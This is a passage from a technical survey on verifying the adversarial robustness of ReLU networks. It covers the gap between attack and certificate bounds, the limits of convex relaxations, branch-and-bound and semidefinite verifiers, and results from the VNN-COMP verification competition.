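In the first six rows, MILP found hardly any adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but it may have run out of time on the images where PGD fails. The last two columns therefore assume that every unsettled image is vulnerable, which is the least favourable assumption for PGD. Even then, the certificate is the larger source of error in all three adversarially trained rows and in the ordinary row at 0.02. In the other two ordinary rows, the time limit leaves it unclear which source of error is larger.

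An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues suggests that many undecided images are robust. On a 500-neuron network, MILP could only place the robust error between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second's to zero, and rescaled the rest. The ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but MILP now finished many more images and put the robust error between 15.03% and 18.26%. If the two networks are about equally robust, most of the original's undecided images had no adversarial example within the budget. This is only a hint, because pruning may have changed the network's robustness.

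The result is reversed in the last three rows of the table. On networks trained with Wong and Kolter's certificate at budgets of 0.2 and above, PGD is further from the exact answer than the linear programs are. These networks are poor classifiers, with ordinary test errors from 16% to 68%, but the comparison is exact. The fast certificate, which is equivalent to Fast-Lin, still overstates their robust error by about 5 to 7 percentage points, more than PGD understates it. Which bound is further from the exact answer therefore depends on the certificate as well as the network.

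### From small networks to large ones

The exact distances are unknown for the networks in the previous section, which have gap ratios of up to 21. The evidence for attributing those gaps to the certificate comes from the small networks. Worst-case theory cannot support that attribution, because the hardness result of Weng and colleagues applies to both bounds.

On a logarithmic scale, the attack causes more than half of the gap only if it overshoots the true distance by a factor of more than the square root of U/L. With CROWN's certificate, U/L is 13.1 for the four-layer MNIST network, so CW's average distance would have to be more than 3.6 times the true average. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, it would have to be more than 4.0 times the true average. In the exact comparisons above, no average overshoot in ℓ∞ exceeded a factor of 1.2, and even a 47% improvement on CW implies a factor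 of about 1.9.

Larger networks may well be harder to attack accurately. On Weng and colleagues' three-layer networks, CW's distance rises from 0.081 with 20 neurons per layer to 0.148 with 1,024, while Fast-Lin's L hardly changes. If the larger network is only as robust as the small one, and CW's distance rises because the attack fails more often, the larger network's r* would be about 0.068. CW would then overshoot by a factor of 2.2, but the certificate would be too low by a factor of 3.1 and would still account for 59% of the gap. The attack would be the main cause only if the larger network's r* were below about 0.057, which would make it less robust than the small one.

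This argument is weaker when the interval is narrow. With a gap ratio of 1.5, an overshoot of 22% is enough to put the attack at fault, and CW came close to that on the three-layer toy network. Salman and colleagues found ratios that small on MNIST networks trained with the certificate, and ratios of at most 2 on CIFAR-10, so the attack could easily be responsible for half of the gap on those networks. On the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, which has 107,496 ReLUs, PGD missed between 0.8 and 1.1 points of the robust error at a budget of 8/255, and the fast certificate added between 0.9 and 1.2, so the two were about equally wrong. Better verifiers raise L, which lowers the threshold, so the attack's share of the gap tends to grow.

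These comparisons don't cover gradient masking. They use plain ReLU classifiers, trained ordinarily, on adversarial examples, or with a penalty that makes them easier to verify, and none has a layer designed to hide its gradients. With Goodfellow's staircase in front of a network, a gradient attack may overestimate the minimal distance by any factor. The exact results on small networks don't show how often similar masking happens by accident in large ones. A tester therefore has to rule out masking on a particular network before attributing a wide interval to a loose certificate.

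## Why fast certificates stay loose

On the small networks that exact solvers can handle, the fast certificate is usually further from r* than the attack is. Fast-Lin and CROWN are exact on the linear layers, so all of their error comes from the unstable ReLUs. Choosing better bounding lines for these ReLUs removes some of the error. The rest comes from relaxing each neuron separately, and no choice of lines can remove it.

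### The triangle around one neuron

If a ReLU's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the smallest convex region that contains its graph is a triangle,

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where y is the neuron's output. At the two ends of the range, the triangle contains only the true output. In between, it also contains outputs that are too high, and the excess is largest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u + |l|). With l = −3 and u = 1 that is 0.75.

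This error grows faster than the radius. Take a first-layer neuron whose input at the original image is h and whose weights have dual norm k. Its range runs from h − εk to h + εk, so the neuron stays stable as long as εk ≤ |h|. Beyond that point the largest error is

((εk)² − h²)/(2εk).

Suppose three neurons all have k = 10, with h = 1, 2 and 3. At ε = 0.15, only the neuron with h = 1 is unstable, and its largest error is 0.42. At ε = 0.3, the neuron with h = 2 is also unstable, and the largest errors are 1.33 for h = 1 and 0.83 for h = 2. Doubling the radius multiplies the total of these errors by about five, because the first neuron's triangle grows and the second neuron adds another.

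The triangles are exact only at the ends of each neuron's input range, and the worst perturbation usually doesn't put every neuron at an end. A single perturbation sets all the neurons' inputs at once, and pushing some of them to their ends usually leaves others in the middle.

The two-neuron network from earlier, with margin 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows this. The inputs to its ReLUs, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, each range from −2ε to 2ε, but |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2ε. When z₁ = 2ε, z₂ must therefore be 0, and so must the second ReLU's output. But the triangle relaxation of the second ReLU covers the whole range from −2ε to 2ε, and at z₂ = 0 it allows any output up to ε. The relaxation therefore allows the two outputs to add up to 3ε, although no real input gives more than 2ε.

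### Errors that build up with depth

A one-neuron network can compute the maximum of two numbers, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is at most 1. The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper edge of its triangle relaxation is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 on the maximum, which reaches 1.5 when both numbers are 1.

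Feeding this result into another such network, as x₃ + ReLU(max(x₁, x₂) − x₃), gives the maximum of three numbers. The new ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, but the relaxation only bounds it above by 1.5. The wider range raises the top edge of the triangle, so the bound on the output becomes 1.9. With the correct range it would have been 1.75, which is still above 1.5 because the relaxation also overestimates max(x₁, x₂). The true maximum stays at 1 as more numbers are added, but a fourth raises the bound to 2.24 and a fifth to 2.55, since each step turns a bound U into 1 + U²/(U + 1).

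Salman and colleagues attribute the looseness of these certificates to the same causes: the error at each unstable neuron, ranges that ignore how the neurons in a layer are related, and loose bounds in early layers, which loosen the bounds in later layers.

### The optimal linear program

Salman and colleagues also show that one calculation limits every certificate that relaxes each neuron separately. Let y₀ be the altered image, zₖ the inputs to the ReLUs in layer k, and yₖ their outputs. With K hidden layers, the smallest margin within the radius is the solution to this problem:

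minimise w·y_K + d

subject to zₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ and yₖ = ReLU(zₖ) for every layer k, with y₀ in the ball of radius ε.

Only the ReLU equations make this hard. The framework replaces each one with two inequalities, g(z) ≤ y ≤ h(z), where g is convex and never above the ReLU between l and u, and h is concave and never below it. Each certificate corresponds to a choice of g and h. The verifiers Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly use one straight line for g and another for h. Interval bound propagation, which tracks only the range of each neuron, sets g to 0 and h to u.

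Whatever the choice, the region between g and h is convex and contains the ReLU's graph, so it also contains the triangle. Let p* be the true smallest margin, p_LP the minimum when every neuron has its triangle, and p_C the minimum for some other choice of g and h. Then

p_C ≤ p_LP ≤ p*.

With the triangle relaxation for every unstable ReLU and an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball, the problem is a linear program (LP). An ℓ2 ball has a curved boundary, so the problem is still convex but no longer linear.

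The triangles depend on l and u, so the optimal procedure also solves two LPs for each hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, working through the layers in order. Fast-Lin and CROWN also compute the exact ranges in the first layer. From there, the smallest triangles in one layer give the narrowest ranges in the next, which again give the smallest triangles. So no method that relaxes neurons one at a time can get tighter bounds than the LP at a later layer. This includes α-CROWN and FROWN, which optimise the lines but still relax each neuron separately.

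For the two-neuron network, the optimal LP gives the same bound as Fast-Lin and CROWN. The pre-activation ranges of −2ε to 2ε are already exact, and both ReLUs lower the margin, so the LP's minimum lies on the top edges of the two triangles. This minimum is 1 − 3ε, so the certified radius is 1/3, while the true radius is 1/2.

The optimal LP can certify a larger distance than CROWN. The earlier theorem of Lyu and colleagues, that CROWN solves the LP, assumes a single line below each neuron, but the triangle relaxation has two lower edges, and the LP can do better where these matter. On the earlier one-input margin Q(x) = 1 − 2x + ReLU(x − 0.2), CROWN certifies 0.5, while the LP certifies 0.8, which is exact.

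### Why the dual does no better

Every minimisation problem has a dual, which gives lower bounds on its minimum. Since p_LP comes from relaxing the ReLUs, one might hope to get a tighter bound from the dual of the original problem, which keeps the ReLUs exact. Dvijotham and colleagues proposed a verifier based on this dual.

On the two-neuron network, the dual drops the equations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and adds two terms to the margin in their place:

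1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + μ₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + μ₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂).

Both added terms are zero for every real input. For any numbers μ₁ and μ₂, the smallest value of this expression is therefore a lower bound on the margin, even though x₁, x₂, z₁ and z₂ now vary independently within their ranges. With μ₁ = μ₂ = 1/2, the expression becomes

1 − x₁ + (z₁/2 − ReLU(z₁)) + (z₂/2 − ReLU(z₂)).

The term −x₁ is at least −ε. Each bracket is smallest at the two ends of its range, where it equals −ε. The bound is therefore 1 − 3ε, the same as without the exact ReLUs, and no other values of μ₁ and μ₂ give a larger one.

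Once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron contributes a linear function of the pair (z, ReLU(z)). A linear function has the same minimum over a graph as over the smallest convex region containing it, so replacing the ReLU graph with the triangle around it doesn't change the dual bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals p_LP. The same holds for sigmoid and tanh networks if the smallest convex region containing each activation's graph replaces the triangle.

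### How much the optimum adds in practice

A theoretical limit matters little if fast methods are far below it, because they can still improve. To measure how far below it they were, Salman and colleagues solved the optimal LPs on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years. The LPs raised the certified radii only slightly, and most of the gap to the attack upper bounds remained.

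The certified percentages improved more visibly. In the seven tests on digit classifiers trained normally or adversarially, the LP lowered the upper bound on robust error, closing 20% to 45% of the gap between the fast certificate's bound and the exact solver's. The solver ran out of time on many images, so the LP's share of the full gap can only be smaller.

The LP did much better on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's certificate at budgets of 0.2 and above, closing 78% to 95% of the distance. The barrier therefore mostly affects networks that were not trained for certification.

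### Rewriting the network

The LP bound depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. Many ReLU networks compute the same function, so perhaps one could always find a version for which the LP bound is exact.

The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a maximum of 1 for x between −1 and 1. Interval bound propagation bounds each ReLU by 1 separately, so it bounds the sum by 2. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs from above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that no way of writing |x| as a ReLU network gives exact interval bounds.

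The triangle has a similar limit, according to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call an analysis precise if it gives the exact output range on every box of inputs. Every convex or monotone piecewise linear function of one input can be written as a ReLU network on which the triangle is precise. With two inputs this fails even for max(x, y), because every ReLU network that computes it has some box on which the triangle bounds are too wide. Yet the largest value of max(x, y) on a box is easy to find, since it is always at the corner where both inputs are largest.

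The result rules out exact bounds, but good approximate bounds are still possible. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and its interval bounds are accurate to within that tolerance. Such a network may be very large, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to find it.

### Relaxing several neurons together

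A multi-neuron relaxation considers several neurons in a layer at once, or a neuron together with more of the layer's inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses the maximum of two numbers, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), as an example. The ReLU's output can never exceed 1 − x₂, because x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1. The triangle relaxation misses this constraint because it bounds the ReLU using only the difference x₁ − x₂. Adding the constraint gives an upper bound of exactly 1, and repeating the step gives the same bound for the maximum of any number of inputs.

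For the two-neuron network, the corresponding constraint is that the two ReLU outputs sum to at most 2ε. A relaxation that includes this constraint certifies a distance of 1/2, the true minimum.

Multi-neuron relaxations can pass the barrier on particular networks, but Mao and colleagues prove that they have a barrier of their own. The tightest possible relaxation of each layer uses the smallest convex region containing all of the layer's input-output pairs. Computing this region is infeasible for a large network, and even on a small one the relaxation can fail to give exact bounds.

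The inputs x₁ and x₂ of their example range from −1 to 1, and the hidden layer computes

a = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and b = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

Further ReLUs then compute |a − 1| + |b − 1|, which is at least 1 for every input in the square. If a or b is zero, its term alone equals 1. If both are positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is again at least 1. But the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) can both occur, and any convex region containing them also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. If the margin were this output minus 0.5, every input in the square would be safe by at least 0.5, but the best layer-by-layer relaxation would give a bound of −0.5 or lower.

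Mao and colleagues extend this to relaxations that cover several consecutive layers at once. A relaxation of the whole network is exact, but for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, a relaxation covering only that fraction is inexact on some network. The proof takes a failing example and inserts layers that copy their inputs unchanged until the relaxation can no longer cover both of the parts that matter.

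They also show that the error in the bound can be arbitrarily large. But that error is in units of the score, so multiplying all the scores by 100 makes it 100 times larger without changing r* or the certified radius. The theorem proves that every such relaxation fails on some network, but not by what factor L falls short of r*.

For any ReLU network and input region, there is an equivalent network that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The triangle relaxation has no such guarantee. But the construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so one must already know those values to build it. Mao and colleagues prove that splitting the input region into pieces, as exact solvers do, also works. The tighter relaxation never needs more pieces than triangles do, and on one example it needs exponentially fewer.

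### No fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation

Weng and colleagues prove a limit that also applies to fast algorithms that do not use convex relaxation. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimal ℓ1 distance of every ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the factor is roughly ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 neurons and 9.2 for 10,000.

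The proof shows that such an algorithm would also approximate set cover better than is possible. Set cover asks for the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain all n elements. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of that number.

Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3, and the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {1, 3}. No single set contains all three elements, but any two sets do, so the smallest cover has size 2. The reduction builds a network with one input per set, which is 1 if we choose the set and 0 if we do not. It has one hidden unit per element,

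vᵢ = 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of the inputs for the sets that contain element i),

which is 1 if some chosen set contains the element and 0 otherwise. The output is ReLU(v₁ + … + vₙ − n + 1), which is 1 if the chosen sets cover every element and 0 if any element is missing.

The original input is all zeros, with no sets chosen, so the output is 0. Choosing only A gives v₁ = v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 0, and the output is still 0. Choosing A and B gives an output of 1. Each chosen set changes one input from 0 to 1, which adds 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. The minimal distance therefore equals the size of the smallest cover, so an algorithm that approximated one would approximate the other equally well.

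This version works only if every input is 0 or 1. An attacker who can use fractions can set A's input to 1 and B's to 0.1. Then v₃ and the output are both 0.1, so the output is positive at a distance of only 1.1.

For real-valued inputs, Weng and colleagues add a unit for each set. The unit is positive only when the set's input exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. Each element's unit takes the maximum over the units of the sets containing it, and the output takes the minimum over all elements, so the output is positive only if the sets with inputs above 1 − 1/d cover every element. In the example, two inputs must exceed 2/3, so the minimal distance is 4/3. In general, the minimal distance is (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest cover, which is close to that size when d is large.

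The theorem uses n for both the number of elements and the size of the network, but the added units make the network larger. If the number of sets is at most some fixed power of the number of elements, the approximation factor that the theorem rules out still grows with the logarithm of the network's size, but the constant in front of the logarithm may be less than 1.

Somewhat more than polynomial time does not help either. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Weng and colleagues show that an algorithm with this guarantee needs time that grows roughly like 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0.

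### Upper bounds, lower bounds and trained networks

The limit applies equally to certificates and attacks, because a guarantee for one gives the same guarantee for the other. Suppose an algorithm always returns a lower bound L that is at most α times too small, so that r*/α ≤ L ≤ r*. Multiplying by α gives r* ≤ αL ≤ αr*, so αL is an upper bound that is at most α times too large. If L = 0.5 and α = 2, the true distance is between 0.5 and 1. Similarly, dividing an upper bound by its guaranteed factor gives a lower bound with the same guarantee.

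The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every ReLU network, including networks that encode hard instances of set cover, but it does not establish how wide the interval must be on a trained network. Networks trained on images may be much easier, and attacks on small ones have come close to the true distance. The approximation result also covers only ℓ1, while most of the evidence on trained networks is for ℓ∞.

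Even for the hard networks, the theorem allows a fast algorithm to find valid bounds L and U that are close together on a particular image. But unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee this for every network and every image.

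## Narrowing the interval from below

The optimal linear program limits only certificates that relax each ReLU separately. A verifier can raise L further by splitting unstable neurons into cases, adding constraints that link several neurons, or tracking how neurons vary together.

### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound combines the exact solver's case splitting with bounds that take little compute. If the bound for the whole region is not positive, the verifier splits an unstable neuron into its "on" and "off" cases. It discards every case whose bound is positive and splits the others again.

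The exact solver needed three cases to prove that the two-neuron network, with margin 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is safe at radius 0.4. Splitting only the first neuron would not raise the certificate above CROWN's 1/3. When that neuron is on, its output is x₁ + x₂ and the second neuron keeps its upper line, so

margin ≥ 1 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − ε.

At x₁ = x₂ = ε this equals 1 − 3ε, the same as without the split. If we also split the second neuron here, the bound is 1 − 2ε in all three cases, so the certificate is exactly r* = 1/2.

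None of these cases needed its defining condition, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 when the first neuron is off, but cases in other networks do. The earlier margin Q(x) = 1 − 2x + ReLU(x − 0.2) has r* = 0.8, and CROWN certifies 0.5. At radius 0.7, the margin with the ReLU off is 1 − 2x, which would fall to −0.4 at x = 0.7. But the ReLU is on there, so that input does not belong to this case.

A linear program could include the condition x ≤ 0.2, but solving one for every case is slow. β-CROWN, a 2021 extension of α-CROWN, instead adds the term β(x − 0.2) to the bound, for some β ≥ 0. The term is never positive when x ≤ 0.2, so the sum is still a lower bound on the margin. With β = 2, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.6. If the ReLU is on, the margin is 0.8 − x, which is at least 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so Q is safe at radius 0.7.

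β-CROWN uses one multiplier for each split neuron and adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent, together with the slopes of the lower lines. Any nonnegative values give a valid bound, so it can stop at any time. It needs no linear-programming solver, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

### The cost of splitting, and which neuron to split

Each split can double the number of cases. To see how fast this number grows, take 20 copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own two pixels, and let the margin be the average of the 20 margins. The minimal distance is still 1/2 and CROWN still certifies 1/3. Splitting the neurons of one copy triples the number of cases, because each copy has the three cases above, and improves the lower bound on that copy's margin from 1 − 3ε to 1 − 2ε.

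| Radius to prove | Copies to split | Cases to bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.40 | 11 | 177,147 |
| 0.45 | 16 | about 43 million |

The first increases in L therefore take little computation, but the last ones before L reaches r* can be infeasible. In a trained network, the number of unstable neurons also grows with the radius, so the required computation rises even faster.

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron can add cases without improving the bound. Suppose the original two-neuron margin also contained the term −0.01·ReLU(x₃). Splitting this third neuron first would not improve the bound, because the worst perturbation puts x₃ at the end of its range, where the triangle relaxation is exact. Both cases would then need the same splits as before, giving six final cases instead of three.

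A simple rule avoids this mistake by ranking each neuron by the product of its triangle's largest error and its weight in the bound. At radius 0.4, that product is 0.4 for each of the first two neurons and 0.002 for the third. More careful rules compute quick bounds for both cases of several candidate neurons before choosing one to split. This takes longer per split but can reduce the number of cases.

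Verifiers can also split the input region. This works well for networks with only a few inputs, but images have too many pixels for it.

### Constraints that link neurons

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that rules out some of the relaxation's impossible behaviours but no real ones. One example is the earlier constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2ε on the outputs of the two-neuron network. GCP-CROWN, which extends β-CROWN to general cutting planes, can use this constraint the way β-CROWN uses a split. It adds γ(y₁ + y₂ − 2ε), which is never positive for real outputs, to the margin 1 − y₁ − y₂. With γ = 1, the outputs cancel and the bound is 1 − 2ε. In the network with 20 copies, GCP-CROWN could prove every radius below 1/2 with 20 such inequalities and no splitting.

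Useful inequalities are hard to find. GCP-CROWN gets them from a mixed-integer programming solver. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which infers them from cases that branch and bound has already proved safe.

Let aᵢ be 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. If the verifier has proved that no adversarial example turns on both neuron 3 and neuron 8, then every adversarial example satisfies a₃ + a₈ ≤ 1. Without this inequality, a relaxation that lets these variables take fractional values might allow a₃ = a₈ = 0.9. The inequality also holds in all the other cases, so it can shorten many other proofs. The paper reports that BICCOS solves benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

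*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the linear bounds as constraints. At radius 0.4, CROWN's bound for the two-neuron network is 0.2 − x₁, which is positive for every x₁ below 0.2, so any adversarial example must have x₁ between 0.2 and 0.4. In this smaller region, each ReLU's input ranges from −0.2 to 0.8 instead of −0.8 to 0.8. The upper lines become 0.8z + 0.16, and the margin is at least 0.68 − 1.6x₁, which is never below 0.04. This proves the network safe at 0.4 without any splits. One round of clipping raises the certificate from 0.33 to about 0.41.

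On larger networks, a verifier clips the region of each case as it goes, so that fewer cases need another split.

### Why bound propagation is weak in ℓ2

The two-neuron network also has a minimal distance of 1/2 in ℓ2, because the attacker's best move is still to change x₁ alone. The ReLU inputs, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, each range from −√2ε to √2ε. Because z₁² + z₂² is at most 2ε², the pair lies in a disk, and z₁ and z₂ can't both be near √2ε. Bound propagation draws the lines for each neuron separately, as if the pair could be anywhere in the square around that disk. Its bound is 1 − x₁ − √2ε, which certifies a distance of about 0.414.

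The mismatch between a ball and the box around it grows with the number of dimensions. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is a factor of 28.

Semidefinite relaxations keep the missing information about how neurons constrain one another. A ReLU with input z and output y is described exactly by the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of real products is. The new variables make it possible to express constraints such as z₁² + z₂² ≤ 2ε². But the matrix has a row for every neuron, and the solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, consider such methods impractical above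 about 10,000 neurons.

SDP-CROWN keeps bound propagation's slopes and improves only the constant term. Take a layer of n ReLUs whose inputs z lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around zero, and a weighted sum of their outputs with weights cᵢ. Both methods bound the sum from below by g·z + h, with the same slopes g. Their constants are

h = −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₁ for bound propagation,

h = −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₂ for SDP-CROWN,

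where min(g, 0) sets the positive slopes to zero. In the two-neuron network both slopes are −1/2 and ρ = √2ε. The ℓ1 norm of the slopes is 1, so bound propagation subtracts √2ε. Their ℓ2 norm is 1/√2, so SDP-CROWN subtracts only ε. The bound becomes 1 − x₁ − ε, and the certificate is exactly 1/2.

The ℓ1 norm of n numbers is at most √n times their ℓ2 norm, so SDP-CROWN's constant is up to √n times smaller in magnitude. The improvement is largest when all the slopes are negative and equal, and disappears when only one slope is negative. Chiu and colleagues also prove that no larger constant is valid for the same slopes. Both results cover a single layer and a ball centred on zero.

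For other centres, the constant depends on one extra parameter per layer. Any positive value gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can tune this parameter along with the slopes. A better constant does not raise the certified radius by the same factor. In the two-neuron network, the constant improves by a factor of 1.41 and the radius by a factor of 1.21.

### SDP-CROWN on trained networks

For each network, Chiu and colleagues compared verifiers on 200 test images at one fixed ℓ2 radius. The table gives the share of images that survived a PGD attack and the share that each method certified. "Lipschitz" is the simplest certificate, based on the product of the layers' operator norms.

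| Network | ℓ2 radius | Survives PGD | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 36% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 16% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 20% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 3% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 36.5% |
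| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5% | 43.5% | 17.5% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5% | 46% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 5% | 47.5% |

On the last network, which has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, β-CROWN leaves 67.5% of the images undecided and takes 289 seconds per image, while SDP-CROWN leaves 9% undecided and takes 73 seconds. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS do little better than β-CROWN on most of these networks, so splitting and cutting planes do not make up for the lost ℓ2 information within the time allowed.

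The first row is an exception. On that small network, GCP-CROWN certified 41% of the images, and a full semidefinite relaxation certified 53%, one percentage point below the attack's figure. The full relaxation took about 18 minutes per image, while SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds.

Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, since otherwise the ℓ2 certificates might have been close to zero. This explains why even the product of operator norms beats β-CROWN on eight of the nine. Results could be very different on ordinarily trained networks. SDP-CROWN's advantage is also specific to ℓ2, because its bound relies on the shape of the ℓ2 ball.

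### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, tests many tools on the same problems. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. A verifier scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for no answer, and −150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for one set of instances can total at most six hours.

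Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN won the competition. This verifier combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN, cutting planes and clipping. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. The 124 it left open were all image classification problems. The table shows its results on some of the sets, including two from the secondary track (the vision transformers and VGG-16).

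| Instances | Parameters per network | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 300 neurons | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers, 7 layers of 250 | 0.6–1.1 million | at most 120 s on average | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
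| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | at most 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows how much exact verification has improved. The original ACAS Xu tests took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The last row is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of its instances let the attacker change only a single pixel.

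The transformer instances help show which end of the interval is loose. The set's organisers used an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and removed every image on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, as well as every image that a CROWN-style certificate could already prove robust. For each remaining image, 1/255 therefore lay between the old L and the old U. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of these 200 images robust at that radius, so the old certificate had been too weak for them. It left the other 75 undecided, and the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of those.

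The filtering also means that these counts are not certified accuracies. The two sets with residual networks likewise exclude the images that CROWN could prove robust, and their networks were trained with CROWN, which tends to make a network easier to certify.

Another set of instances, ReluSplitter, shows that part of the difficulty comes from how the network is written. Its networks were rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The rewriting leaves r* unchanged, but α,β-CROWN left 49 of the 220 instances open, and the next best tool left 143.

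### When a proof is wrong

A lower bound is reliable only if the program that computes it is correct. One set in the 2025 competition contained 50 instances with counterexamples that its creators had hidden from attacks such as PGD. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but the verifiers NeuralSAT and CORA wrongly reported 12 and 18 of these instances, respectively, as safe. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the tool NNV, whose methods include one with only probabilistic guarantees, reported 190 of 200 instances as safe. Other tools produced counterexamples for 19 of those 190 once the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding.

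Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer evaluates it with limited precision. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that fooled a network on one machine but not on another. Rounding can therefore make a proof and a counterexample seem to contradict each other very close to r*, so an interval whose ends nearly meet may depend on the hardware.

VNN-COMP 2026 tightened its rules because a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Earlier rules allowed this by accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted region, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A counterexample's input must now lie strictly within the region. If the network's output misses the counterexample condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its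 points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

### Cheap verifiers first

One valid proof from any verifier is enough to certify an input, so it makes sense to run a fast verifier on every image and a slow one only on the images the fast one fails to certify. NNV's competition entry works this way. It looks for counterexamples by simulation, then tries a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis where feasible.

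*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) tested a linear-programming verifier followed by a semidefinite one on an MNIST network. The linear-programming verifier certified 14% of the images, and the semidefinite verifier, run alone, certified 22%. Together they certified 36%, against an upper limit of 48%. Running both took 72 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for the semidefinite verifier alone.

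In theory, the cascade should certify about as many images as its tighter verifier but run faster. Here the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, and it apparently missed every image that the cheaper verifier certified, since the 14% and 22% add up to exactly 36%. The gain in accuracy may therefore be due more to that solver's failures than to cascading in general. Maleki and Adibi also add the semidefinite constraints in steps and stop as soon as the proof succeeds. They report that this cuts running time by up to about 90%.

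The same idea applies to distances. CROWN and an attack give a starting interval, and the slow verifier then tests only radii inside it. For the four-layer MNIST network with a gap ratio of 13.1, testing the geometric mean of L and U each time would bring the ratio below 1.1 in five calls if every call ended in a proof or a counterexample. If a call times out, neither bound changes, and the search has to try a smaller radius to raise L or a larger one to lower U.

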